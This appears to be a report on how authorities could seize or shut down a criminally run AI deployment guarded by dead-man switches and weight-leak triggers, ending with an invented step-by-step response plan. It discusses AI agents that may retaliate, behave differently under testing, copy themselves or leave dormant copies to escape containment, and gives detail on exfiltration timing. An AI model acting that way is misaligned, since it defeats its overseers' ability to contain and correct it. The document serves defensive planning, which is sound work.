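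The technology therefore exists, and agents use at least some of it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a host tries to seize an agent from an enclave against the wishes of the agent's operator. One would be useful because the designs mainly address theft and tampering, and a seizure team has different aims.

One of those aims is to stop the program, and an enclave doesn't prevent that. The host still controls the power and the network, so it can switch off a program it can't read. This loses the evidence but stops the harm on that machine.

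An enclave can also help investigators by producing an attestation, a signed statement identifying the code it is running. If the operator has published that code to win customers' trust, police can read it without touching the target and use the attestation to check that the target is running the same version. If the code is unpublished, the attestation gives them only its fingerprint. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* also notes that an enclave's protection depends on how good its code and attestation process are. A flaw in either might let investigators in, but they would have to find it before they could plan a seizure around it.

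### Testing a seized copy

Reading the code can reveal triggers in the ordinary programs around an AI model, as it would have in Davis Lu's case. But an agent might also decide to retaliate, as BlackCat's administrator did. That decision would come from the weights, the agent's instructions and whatever it had just read, so it would not appear in the code. Nobody can reliably predict it by examining the weights.

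Investigators can run a copy of the AI system on disconnected computers and test how it responds to a simulated outage, a failed login or a news report of the operator's arrest. They can repeat each test hundreds of times. The FBI had no equivalent way to test how BlackCat's human administrator would respond.

If a copy shows no reprisal in *n* independent tests, investigators can be 95% confident that the chance of a reprisal is below roughly 3/*n*, or about 1% after 300 tests. This assumes that the tests closely resemble the real seizure, which is doubtful. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warned in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that models may behave differently in tests. An agent might notice, for example, that nobody outside answers it. The copy also lacks anything the original has learned since it was copied.

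A bad test result is more informative than a clean one. If the copy starts sending out data in 40 of 100 tests where its network connection fails, the team has a strong reason not to begin the seizure by cutting the connection.

The team needs the weights for these tests. If the operator uses a model that anyone can download, police can get the same weights without touching the target, and need only the agent's instructions and stored notes. If the weights are private and stay inside an enclave, the team may have to seize the system without testing anything first.

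### From arrest to revoked credentials

When a person runs the service, the arrests of Ulbricht and Cazes are still good examples to follow. The operator's laptop may be logged in to the hosting account, and seizing it unlocked may give police control of every machine the operator rents.

Copying a laptop will no longer capture every key, though. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) proposes keeping an agent's signing keys in a security chip, smart card or similar device that signs messages without releasing the keys, so a copy of the computer's memory can't contain them. If an operator signed his heartbeats this way, examiners who copied the whole laptop still couldn't send one. They would have to keep the signing device working and connected, and have any login it requires.

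When an AI agent holds the credentials, police can revoke the access it uses, since there is no person to pull away from a keyboard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists revoking credentials, isolating the network and shutting down the infrastructure as fallbacks for an AI system that can't be shut down normally.

Most credentials depend on a company that can cancel them, such as a host, a bank or a domain registry. A signing service like Turnkey can apply rules before it signs anything, so a court order might make it stop signing for an agent without anyone extracting the key. Usually nobody can cancel a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the agent holds itself. Police would have to watch the wallet's payments, as they did with the bitcoin address that led them back to Hansa.

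The companies should act at the same moment, because an agent that loses its bank account on Monday could move its other assets before the other companies act on Tuesday.

Agents may also be easier to deceive than people. According to *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, OpenClaw, a widely used program for running agents, lost private keys to a malicious email in under five minutes in early 2026. Police might likewise use an undercover message to get an agent to do something useful, as they did with Ulbricht. But the agent's reaction would be hard to predict, and developers are working to fix such weaknesses.

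### Running the service in secret

A covert takeover of an AI service could require less impersonation than the takeover of Hansa did. Customers mostly talk to the model, which would keep answering as before. Police would have to impersonate the operator only to his partners and to customers with complaints.

Police running the model would also become responsible for each harmful answer. If customers were using it to write fraudulent messages, police could make it refuse the worst requests and blame a technical fault, as the Dutch police did when they deleted Hansa's photos. That would limit the harm, though customers might leave sooner.

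Attestation could prevent this kind of change. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* proposes a scheme in which a payment goes through only if the agent proves that it is running approved code on genuine hardware. A partner who made the same check would notice if police altered the program or substituted another server. Police would then have to leave the original program running and control only the traffic to and from it. There is no public case of anyone using attestation to protect a criminal service.

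Taking over an AI agent covertly means controlling what it can observe. The host can let the agent keep working while holding back its harmful messages. The agent might notice that some of its actions have no effect, so the takeover would probably stay hidden for hours or days, rather than a month as the Hansa takeover did. As far as is publicly known, nobody has tested this in a real seizure.

### Seconds instead of hours

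If a program checks its surroundings every second and reacts within a second, the team has about two seconds to take control, whereas moving Hansa took three days. An AI agent may react more slowly if it has to call its model before each step, but an operator can also run a simple script that reacts without the model.

The team therefore has to remain undetected or act almost instantly. Many services run on virtual machines, which the host can freeze from outside. A frozen program can't detect the seizure or respond to it, and the host can often save its memory as well. If the operator is an AI agent, freezing the machines it runs on along with the service stops both, which an arrest can't do. Freezing is of limited use against a human operator, who can still act from his own computer.

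Freezing has limits too. Accelerator memory is harder to save than ordinary machine memory, and an enclave would keep the saved memory unreadable. A dead-man switch on a computer elsewhere keeps counting down during the freeze. The host also has to freeze every machine at once. If a deployment uses 20 machines and each freeze has a 99% chance of working in time, the chance that all 20 work is only about 82%.

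### Copies on other machines

Software that controls its own credentials can rent another computer and start again there. Even an operator who loses all his machines may be able to restart the service from a copy of the weights on a memory stick.

A leak trigger that publishes the weights would make this worse, because anyone could then run the model, including people with worse intentions than the operator. The harm depends on the model. Publishing one that is already free to download does no further harm, while a stolen model with dangerous abilities could be the most damaging thing in the deployment. The team should find out which kind of model it is before deciding how much risk to accept.

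Models have already copied themselves in tests. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported in 2026 that the success rate for one complete test sequence had risen within a year from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models, and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Experts told Live Science that it was too soon to panic. Self-copying is easier on a test network than on the internet, where owners patch their computers and somebody may notice the traffic.

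Zhou and Freeman expect a population of small models on household devices to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month. Defenders would have to remove more than half of the copies every three days to make the number fall. If they removed 40%, the population would still grow by a fifth every three days.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short period after a capable system escapes when it still depends on computers that authorities can identify and hasn't yet set up spares. The methods in the police cases would help most during this period. Later, the system might leave dormant copies that restart when the emergency seems to be over. The paper's example is hypothetical, but it resembles the case of the botnet Srizbi, whose infected computers were still there when its operators found new servers.

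Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops the system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes it. Ending containment before neutralisation is complete would let the system operate freely again. The distinction is sensible, but he offers no easy way to confirm that no copy is left. His most certain option is to replace the affected equipment or leave restrictions in place indefinitely, which he thinks governments are unlikely to do short of an extreme catastrophe.

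### Plans for losing control of an AI system

Most published emergency plans address AI that escapes everyone's control, not an operator who protects his service from the police. The two situations still pose some of the same problems.

Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that companies write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments keep track of computing resources. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines five warning levels. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. By that description, the events of 2026 had reached at least Level 2. The scale helps officials follow a trend, but a seizure team also needs to know whether the system it is about to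 seize will react badly.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes degrees of loss of control and offers tools for preparing. Gruetzemacher covers the response in more detail and matches measures to severity. The mildest class includes isolating a single system or data centre, which would cover most deployments run by one criminal group. The next involves cutting networks or closing groups of data centres. The most severe includes shutting down power supplies and could harm billions of people, so he reserves it for an imminent loss of human control over the world.

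The middle class works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach. Gruetzemacher says this needs checking in advance, because a capable system might have spread to consumer devices. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may also fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

One of Gruetzemacher's proposals reverses the logic of the dead-man switch. He wants AI systems to have circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt stock trading during a crash. If somebody tampers with the breaker, the system should disconnect by default. A host could apply this by running a powerful model only while valid authorisations keep arriving. Withholding the next authorisation would then stop the model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* adds a design rule that would help here: a deployment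 should never depend on anything that prevents a safe emergency shutdown.

Such rules could lead to fewer dangerous deployments at legitimate companies, but a criminal won't install a circuit breaker, so his host would have to. Bulletproof hosts won't install one either, though the ordinary data centres they rent space from might.

### Who could order a seizure

Police may not need a new law to seize the computers used by an AI deployment that is committing crimes, even if the AI can't be a defendant. A search warrant describes a place and what to take from it, so investigators can use one without naming a suspect. The court in the Coreflood case also acted against unnamed defendants.

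Stopping a system because of what it might do is harder. The US government did so in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* describes the order as an export control. According to NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, Anthropic could not separate American users from others, so it had to disable access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with checks on users' nationality.

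A letter was enough to stop two leading models because the company obeyed it, but sending one would be the worst first step against an operator who has set a self-destruct or leak trigger.

State laws add little to the power to stop a system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, where the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they presumably don't cover criminal gangs. Officials can learn from the reports that something has gone wrong, but the reported duties don't give them the power to switch a model off.

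*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The bill would let the Commerce Department, and no other agency, suspend an AI model. The department would first have to convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

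Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. His objection is reasonable, but a court that had just found an imminent risk to more than 50 lives would be unlikely to ignore that harm. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

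For a protected deployment, the procedure may be a bigger problem than the threshold. If the developer can argue about its losses before the judge decides, an operator with a trigger learns about the seizure before it happens. In the Coreflood case, the judge approved the seizure first, and the defendants could object afterwards. A law on dangerous AI systems could allow the same order when the government shows that a warning would itself cause harm. The law should also state that a ban on other agencies suspending a model doesn't affect ordinary warrants for a criminal's servers.

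*Alex Sobel's amendment* to a British cyber security bill proposed giving ministers last-resort powers to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an emergency. Computer Weekly reported that the government had not endorsed the proposal. On 4 September 2026, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

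Unlike an order to an AI company, an order to a data centre works even when the operator is unknown, hostile or an AI agent, because the host can cut the power without being able to read the machine. But the order reaches only data centres in the country that issues it. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, made a similar point in ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem*. He welcomed emergency powers but warned that they do not reduce Britain's reliance on foreign technology.

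China has made more practical preparations. A national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

Slow approval does limited damage while the target suspects nothing. Icelandic authorities took 41 days to copy Silk Road's server, and the market was still there. But if a model were already copying itself and the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would become about 13,000 in that time. To act within the period Gruetzemacher describes, officials would need to settle beforehand which judge or minister can approve a shutdown at night and which hosts will carry it out.

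## A worked plan for stopping a protected AI deployment

Participants in the RAND exercise on rogue AI agents wanted a detailed response plan before any crisis, but Gruetzemacher noted that researchers have written a lot about preventing a loss of control over AI and very little about what to do afterwards. The case below is invented, including its hosts, times and probabilities, but the file sizes and the hosts' tools are real.

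### The invented case

A criminal rents machines from two ordinary hosting companies, Host A and Host B, in different countries. He runs a complete copy of the same trillion-parameter AI model at each. Customers pay to use it to break into company networks. Nobody has published the weights, and the operator has boasted that they will be released if anyone interferes with his service.

A small program on a separate machine at Host A signs a heartbeat every 6 hours and sends it to a receiver elsewhere. If the receiver gets no heartbeat for 24 hours, it releases the weights. Courts in both countries have approved the seizure. None of the machines uses an enclave.

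At first the responders don't know where the receiver is. It might fetch the weights from the hosts when it fires, or a copy might already exist elsewhere. Almost every later decision depends on which is true.

### How long the weights take to leave

At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending them takes about 13 minutes over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second, and a little over 9 days at 10 megabits a second.

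The figures for a real model are similar. Mistral, a French AI company, released the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model locally, lists the version with roughly one byte per parameter at 1,115 gigabytes. This is slightly more than the parameter count suggests, probably because some parts of the model use more than one byte per parameter.

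Unsloth also offers compressed versions, which store most parameters less precisely. The smallest takes up 233 gigabytes, and its top prediction for the next piece of text matches the full model's about 91% of the time, so a thief might well settle for it.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented model | 1,000 GB | 13 minutes | 9.3 days |
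| Large 4, about one byte per parameter | 1,115 GB | 15 minutes | 10.3 days |
| Large 4, about half a byte per parameter | 605 GB | 8 minutes | 5.6 days |
| Large 4, smallest version | 233 GB | 3 minutes | 2.2 days |
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | Instantly | Instantly |

If the operator has prepared a compressed version of that size, a limit of 10 megabits a second gives the responders about two days instead of nine, or only 26 hours if the receiver can fetch half of it from each host.

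### Why limit traffic instead of cutting it

A heartbeat is tiny, so a traffic limit can let it through while making a leak of the weights very slow. At 10 megabits a second, a 1-kilobyte heartbeat takes less than a thousandth of a second to send.

Cutting the line stops both. The last heartbeat will be at most 6 hours old, so the receiver fires 18 to 24 hours after the cut. If the two hosts have the only copies, this does no harm as long as both lines stay cut, because the receiver has nothing to fetch. If there is a copy elsewhere, cutting the line causes the release the responders were trying to prevent. They should limit traffic instead until they know whether another copy exists.

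Anthropic uses the same property of model weights to protect its own. When it tightened security for Claude Opus 4, it began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that store the weights, so that stealing them would take a long time and the unusual traffic would reveal the theft. It called these controls preliminary. Anthropic was protecting computers it runs itself, whereas the responders have to rely on two hosting companies and hide the limit from a customer.

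Hosts already have tools to limit a machine's network traffic. *Quality of Service (QoS)*, from the manual for the cloud software OpenStack, explains how an administrator can add a limit to an existing machine's network connection and remove it later. By default, customers can't create such limits. For hosts that use other software, Red Hat's *14.5.9. Setting Network Interface Bandwidth Parameters* documents a command that limits a virtual machine's outgoing traffic separately from its incoming traffic.

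Where the host applies the limit matters. A model this large probably needs at least two machines at each host, and they exchange data constantly. Slowing that exchange would cripple the model, and the operator would notice. If each machine has its own limit, the total allowed traffic also grows with the number of machines. Four machines sending 10 megabits a second each could get the full terabyte out in 2.3 days.

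A traffic limit at the gateway, where the customer's network meets the internet, avoids both problems. The machines behind it share one total and can still exchange data with each other at full speed. But according to OpenStack, a gateway limit doesn't apply to traffic from machines with their own public addresses, so the host has to limit those addresses separately and count their traffic towards the total.

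The operator will notice a limit on outgoing traffic if it is too low. Text takes up little space, so a chat service can have many customers and still send very little data. If recordings show that this one never sends more than 6 megabits a second, a limit of 10 megabits a second should go unnoticed. Customers who use the model to steal large files would see a slowdown, but the limit would also protect their victims.

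A leak could also crowd out the heartbeat. Red Hat's *Chapter 9. Using Quality of Service (QoS) policies to manage data traffic* explains that the system drops any traffic above the limit. That could include heartbeat messages as well as pieces of the weights. Most programs resend lost messages, so the heartbeat would probably get through late. Still, the host should give the heartbeat program's machine its own small limit, separate from the shared one.

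### If an encrypted copy is already outside

The approach fails if the operator has already stored an encrypted copy of the weights where other people can download it. The receiver then needs to publish only the key, which is too short for any usable traffic limit to delay. The receiver may already have the key, in which case nothing has to leave either host.

The responders then have to keep the trigger from firing or accept the release. They can look for the encrypted copy and ask whoever stores it to take it down, but this helps only if nobody has downloaded it. They can also prepare for a release by warning the companies whose software the model is good at attacking, although warning too many people may alert the operator.

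Suppose the hosts' traffic records show that only 90 gigabytes have left the machines since the operator rented them. That is less than the size of the smallest version in the table, so a complete copy has probably not left from there. But the source from which the operator got the weights may still have a copy, and the records of incoming traffic may show where that source is.

### The order of work

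The system sends heartbeats at 1 and 7 o'clock, both a.m. and p.m. The responders have spent the previous week mapping the system by recording its traffic, copying the machine that runs the heartbeat program and reading the program's code. They have also identified the operator and learned when he usually works.

| When | What the responders do | When the switch fires if no more heartbeats arrive |
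|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 1:05 pm | Limit outgoing traffic at both hosts | Wednesday, 1 pm |
| Tuesday, 7 pm | Check that the heartbeat gets through | Wednesday, 7 pm |
| Tuesday, 7:10 pm | Arrest the operator and seize his unlocked laptop | Wednesday, 7 pm |
| Wednesday, 1 am | Check the next heartbeat, then copy the machines | Thursday, 1 am |
| Wednesday, daytime | Find the receiver, copy it and disarm it | At least 18 hours later |
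| Wednesday, 7:10 pm | Freeze the model at both hosts | Thursday, 7 pm |
| From then on | Keep the heartbeat going and look for other copies | 24 hours after the last heartbeat |

The team limits traffic before the arrest because a partner is most likely to send a panic command when the arrest happens. If that command starts a leak, the limit is already in place. The team waits for the 7 pm heartbeat before making the arrest, to confirm that the limit doesn't block it and to have nearly the full 24 hours if the arrest goes wrong.

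Before Tuesday, both hosts should name an employee who can act at any hour and make sure that nothing else, such as an unpaid bill or a victim's complaint, stops the machines. Automatic safety systems are a newer risk. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". That is sensible for a company's own agents, but a host with similar automation could stop the heartbeat before anyone had checked what depended on it.

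### The laptop and the heartbeat

The responders need to search the operator's laptop for his passwords to both hosts, the location of the receiver and any instructions for disarming it. The recorded traffic may already show the receiver's address, but not if the heartbeat travels through Tor. In that case the laptop is the best chance of finding it.

The heartbeat program signs its messages on its own, so the team mostly has to leave that machine alone until someone copies the signing key. If the 1 am heartbeat doesn't go out, the team has 18 hours to find out why.

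The responders also have to check whether the program needs anything from the operator, such as a weekly login. The program's code should show this. The laptop may show when he last logged in, which would tell them how much time remains before the next login is due.

### Copying without isolating

Standard procedures for copying a suspicious machine are dangerous here. *Automate incident response and forensics*, by Kauffman and Jakubowski, describes one for Amazon's cloud. An administrator labels the machine for analysis, and the system copies its memory and disk. The system then blocks all traffic in and out of the machine, even if the copying fails.

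That precaution is right for an ordinary hacked server, but on the machine that sends the heartbeat it would start the 24-hour count. A team that had gone home after starting the copy might not find out until morning. Another procedure, from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, copies the disks, then isolates the machine and captures its memory. It also protects the machine against accidental deletion. The responders should adopt that protection but leave out the isolation.

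Kauffman and Jakubowski's procedure also requires Amazon's command-line program on the target machine and downloads it if it isn't there. An operator could notice the download, so it is better to run the procedure after the arrest or copy the machine from outside. The procedure works only on certain Linux machines, and they say it isn't meant to produce court evidence, so prosecutors would need a more carefully documented copy.

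If the target is a virtual machine, the host can copy its disk from outside. Arch Linux's *VIRSH(1)*, the manual page for a common management tool, documents commands for copying a virtual machine's disk and for limiting how fast a running machine can read from it. Limiting disk reads also slows a leak, unless the machine sends the weights from memory. A host that rents out whole physical machines may have neither option. It would then have to limit traffic in its own network equipment and rely on the laptop for access to the disks.

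The team should make the copies soon after a heartbeat. If copying freezes the machine for 20 minutes at 1:10 am, it will be running again well before the next heartbeat is due at 7. The same freeze at 6:55 would make that heartbeat late. The receiver would tolerate the delay, but a watchful partner might not.

### Disarming the receiver and stopping the model

Once the team has found the receiver, it should copy that machine too and run the copy with no network connection. Moving the copy's clock forward by 24 hours shows what the receiver does after a day of silence. The team can then make its change on the copy, such as removing the release command, and move the clock forward again to see whether the change works. The team should touch the real receiver only after the change has worked on the copy.

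The receiver may also send a signal to another machine. If its code does this, the team has to trace that signal before changing anything. Skipping one heartbeat won't show whether the disarming worked, because a still-armed switch would also do nothing for the first 24 hours.

The responders leave the model running during this work because the receiver might check that the model still answers. The receiver's code should show whether it does. Both hosts then freeze the model's four machines at the same moment. If one freeze fails, the traffic limit keeps the damage small. A machine sending at 10 megabits a second can send 375 megabytes in five minutes, less than a two-thousandth of the weights.

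The team leaves the heartbeat program running. It does no harm, costs almost nothing, and would also keep any undiscovered second receiver from triggering. The team can decide in a few weeks whether to stop it.

### Checking for surviving copies

The search should start with the operator's own equipment. Unsloth recommends a computer with 256 gigabytes of memory for the smallest version of Large 4, and says a Mac Studio desktop should work. A copy of the weights fits on a large memory stick, so the team searching his home should take every drive that could hold 233 gigabytes.

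Investigators often look for a known file by its fingerprint, but a compressed copy has a different fingerprint from the original. They should also look for any very large file, and for signs on the laptop that someone compressed the model.

They should then trace how the operator got the weights to both hosts. He may have used a storage service whose account he has forgotten. The laptop's saved passwords and his payment records are good places to look for such an account.

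Someone who already has a private copy may never connect it to the internet. Somani and colleagues warned that dangers from openly available models are hard to detect because people can use and change them unmonitored, and the same is true of a leaked copy in a stranger's home. Responders can't rule out copies beyond those they have found, so they should tell the model's original developer and the companies it was used against to expect another.

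### When to stop at once

The plan lets a criminal service run for 30 hours after the traffic limit begins. Suppose that a release would do 1,000 units of harm and that the plan has a 10% chance of ending in one. Stopping everything immediately, including the heartbeat, would raise that chance to 50% and add 400 units of expected harm. It would therefore be better than the plan only if the service did more than about 13 units of harm an hour.

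Usually, though, the responders can freeze the model and leave the heartbeat program running, which ends the service's harm just as quickly. Suppose this has a 20% chance of ending in a release, because the receiver might be checking on the model. It is then better than the full plan if the service does more than about 3 units of harm an hour, and always better than stopping everything. The responders need to stop everything only if they can't separate the model from the heartbeat program, for example because both run on one machine that the host can only switch off.

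The team should agree beforehand on what justifies an early freeze, because nobody will have reliable figures during an emergency. An attack that endangers lives should be enough, since an attack on a hospital can kill someone the same night. The harm from a release would mostly come over the following weeks and months, and software companies could use some of that time to fix the weaknesses the model exploits. But a release is permanent, while an attack eventually ends, so preventing a few more stolen passwords wouldn't justify the risk.

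The team should also freeze the model if it starts renting computers or copying itself, because they would then have more machines to find every hour. A leak of the weights is less urgent while the limit holds. During a leak, traffic would stay at the limit instead of rising and falling with customers' use, and only 4.5 gigabytes would leave each host in an hour. That gives the team time to lower the limit to 100 kilobits a second. At that speed, a heartbeat still takes less than a tenth of a second to send, while even a 233-gigabyte version of the weights would take seven months. Customers would complain, but stopping the leak matters more than keeping them happy.

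### If one host acts early

Suppose Host B switches off its machines at 3 pm on Tuesday, four hours before the planned arrest. The heartbeat still comes from Host A, so the count hasn't started. But the operator will see that half his service is missing, and he may send a panic command to the other half.

Host A should keep running but lower its traffic limit. The arrest team should move as soon as the operator is at his laptop, as the police in Bangkok did after the AlphaBay server crashed. Host B should keep the disks and tell its customer there was a power fault. Host A's managers may want to switch off too, if only to avoid blame, and the responders must persuade them not to.

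Host A acting early is worse. The last heartbeat went out at 1 pm, so at 3 pm the responders have 22 hours left. If Host A only disconnected or froze the machine, it can reverse that in minutes. If it cut the power, the signing key may be gone from memory, and the team would have to get it from the laptop or from the memory copy it made during mapping. The risk of losing the key is a good reason to make that copy, despite the added risk of doing so.

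If nobody can restore the heartbeat or disarm the receiver, leaving Host B connected no longer protects anything. The responders should copy what they can from it and disconnect it well before 1 pm on Wednesday, so that the receiver can't fetch the weights. This prevents the release unless there is a copy elsewhere, in which case the responders will have had most of a day to look for it and to warn the people a release would hurt.
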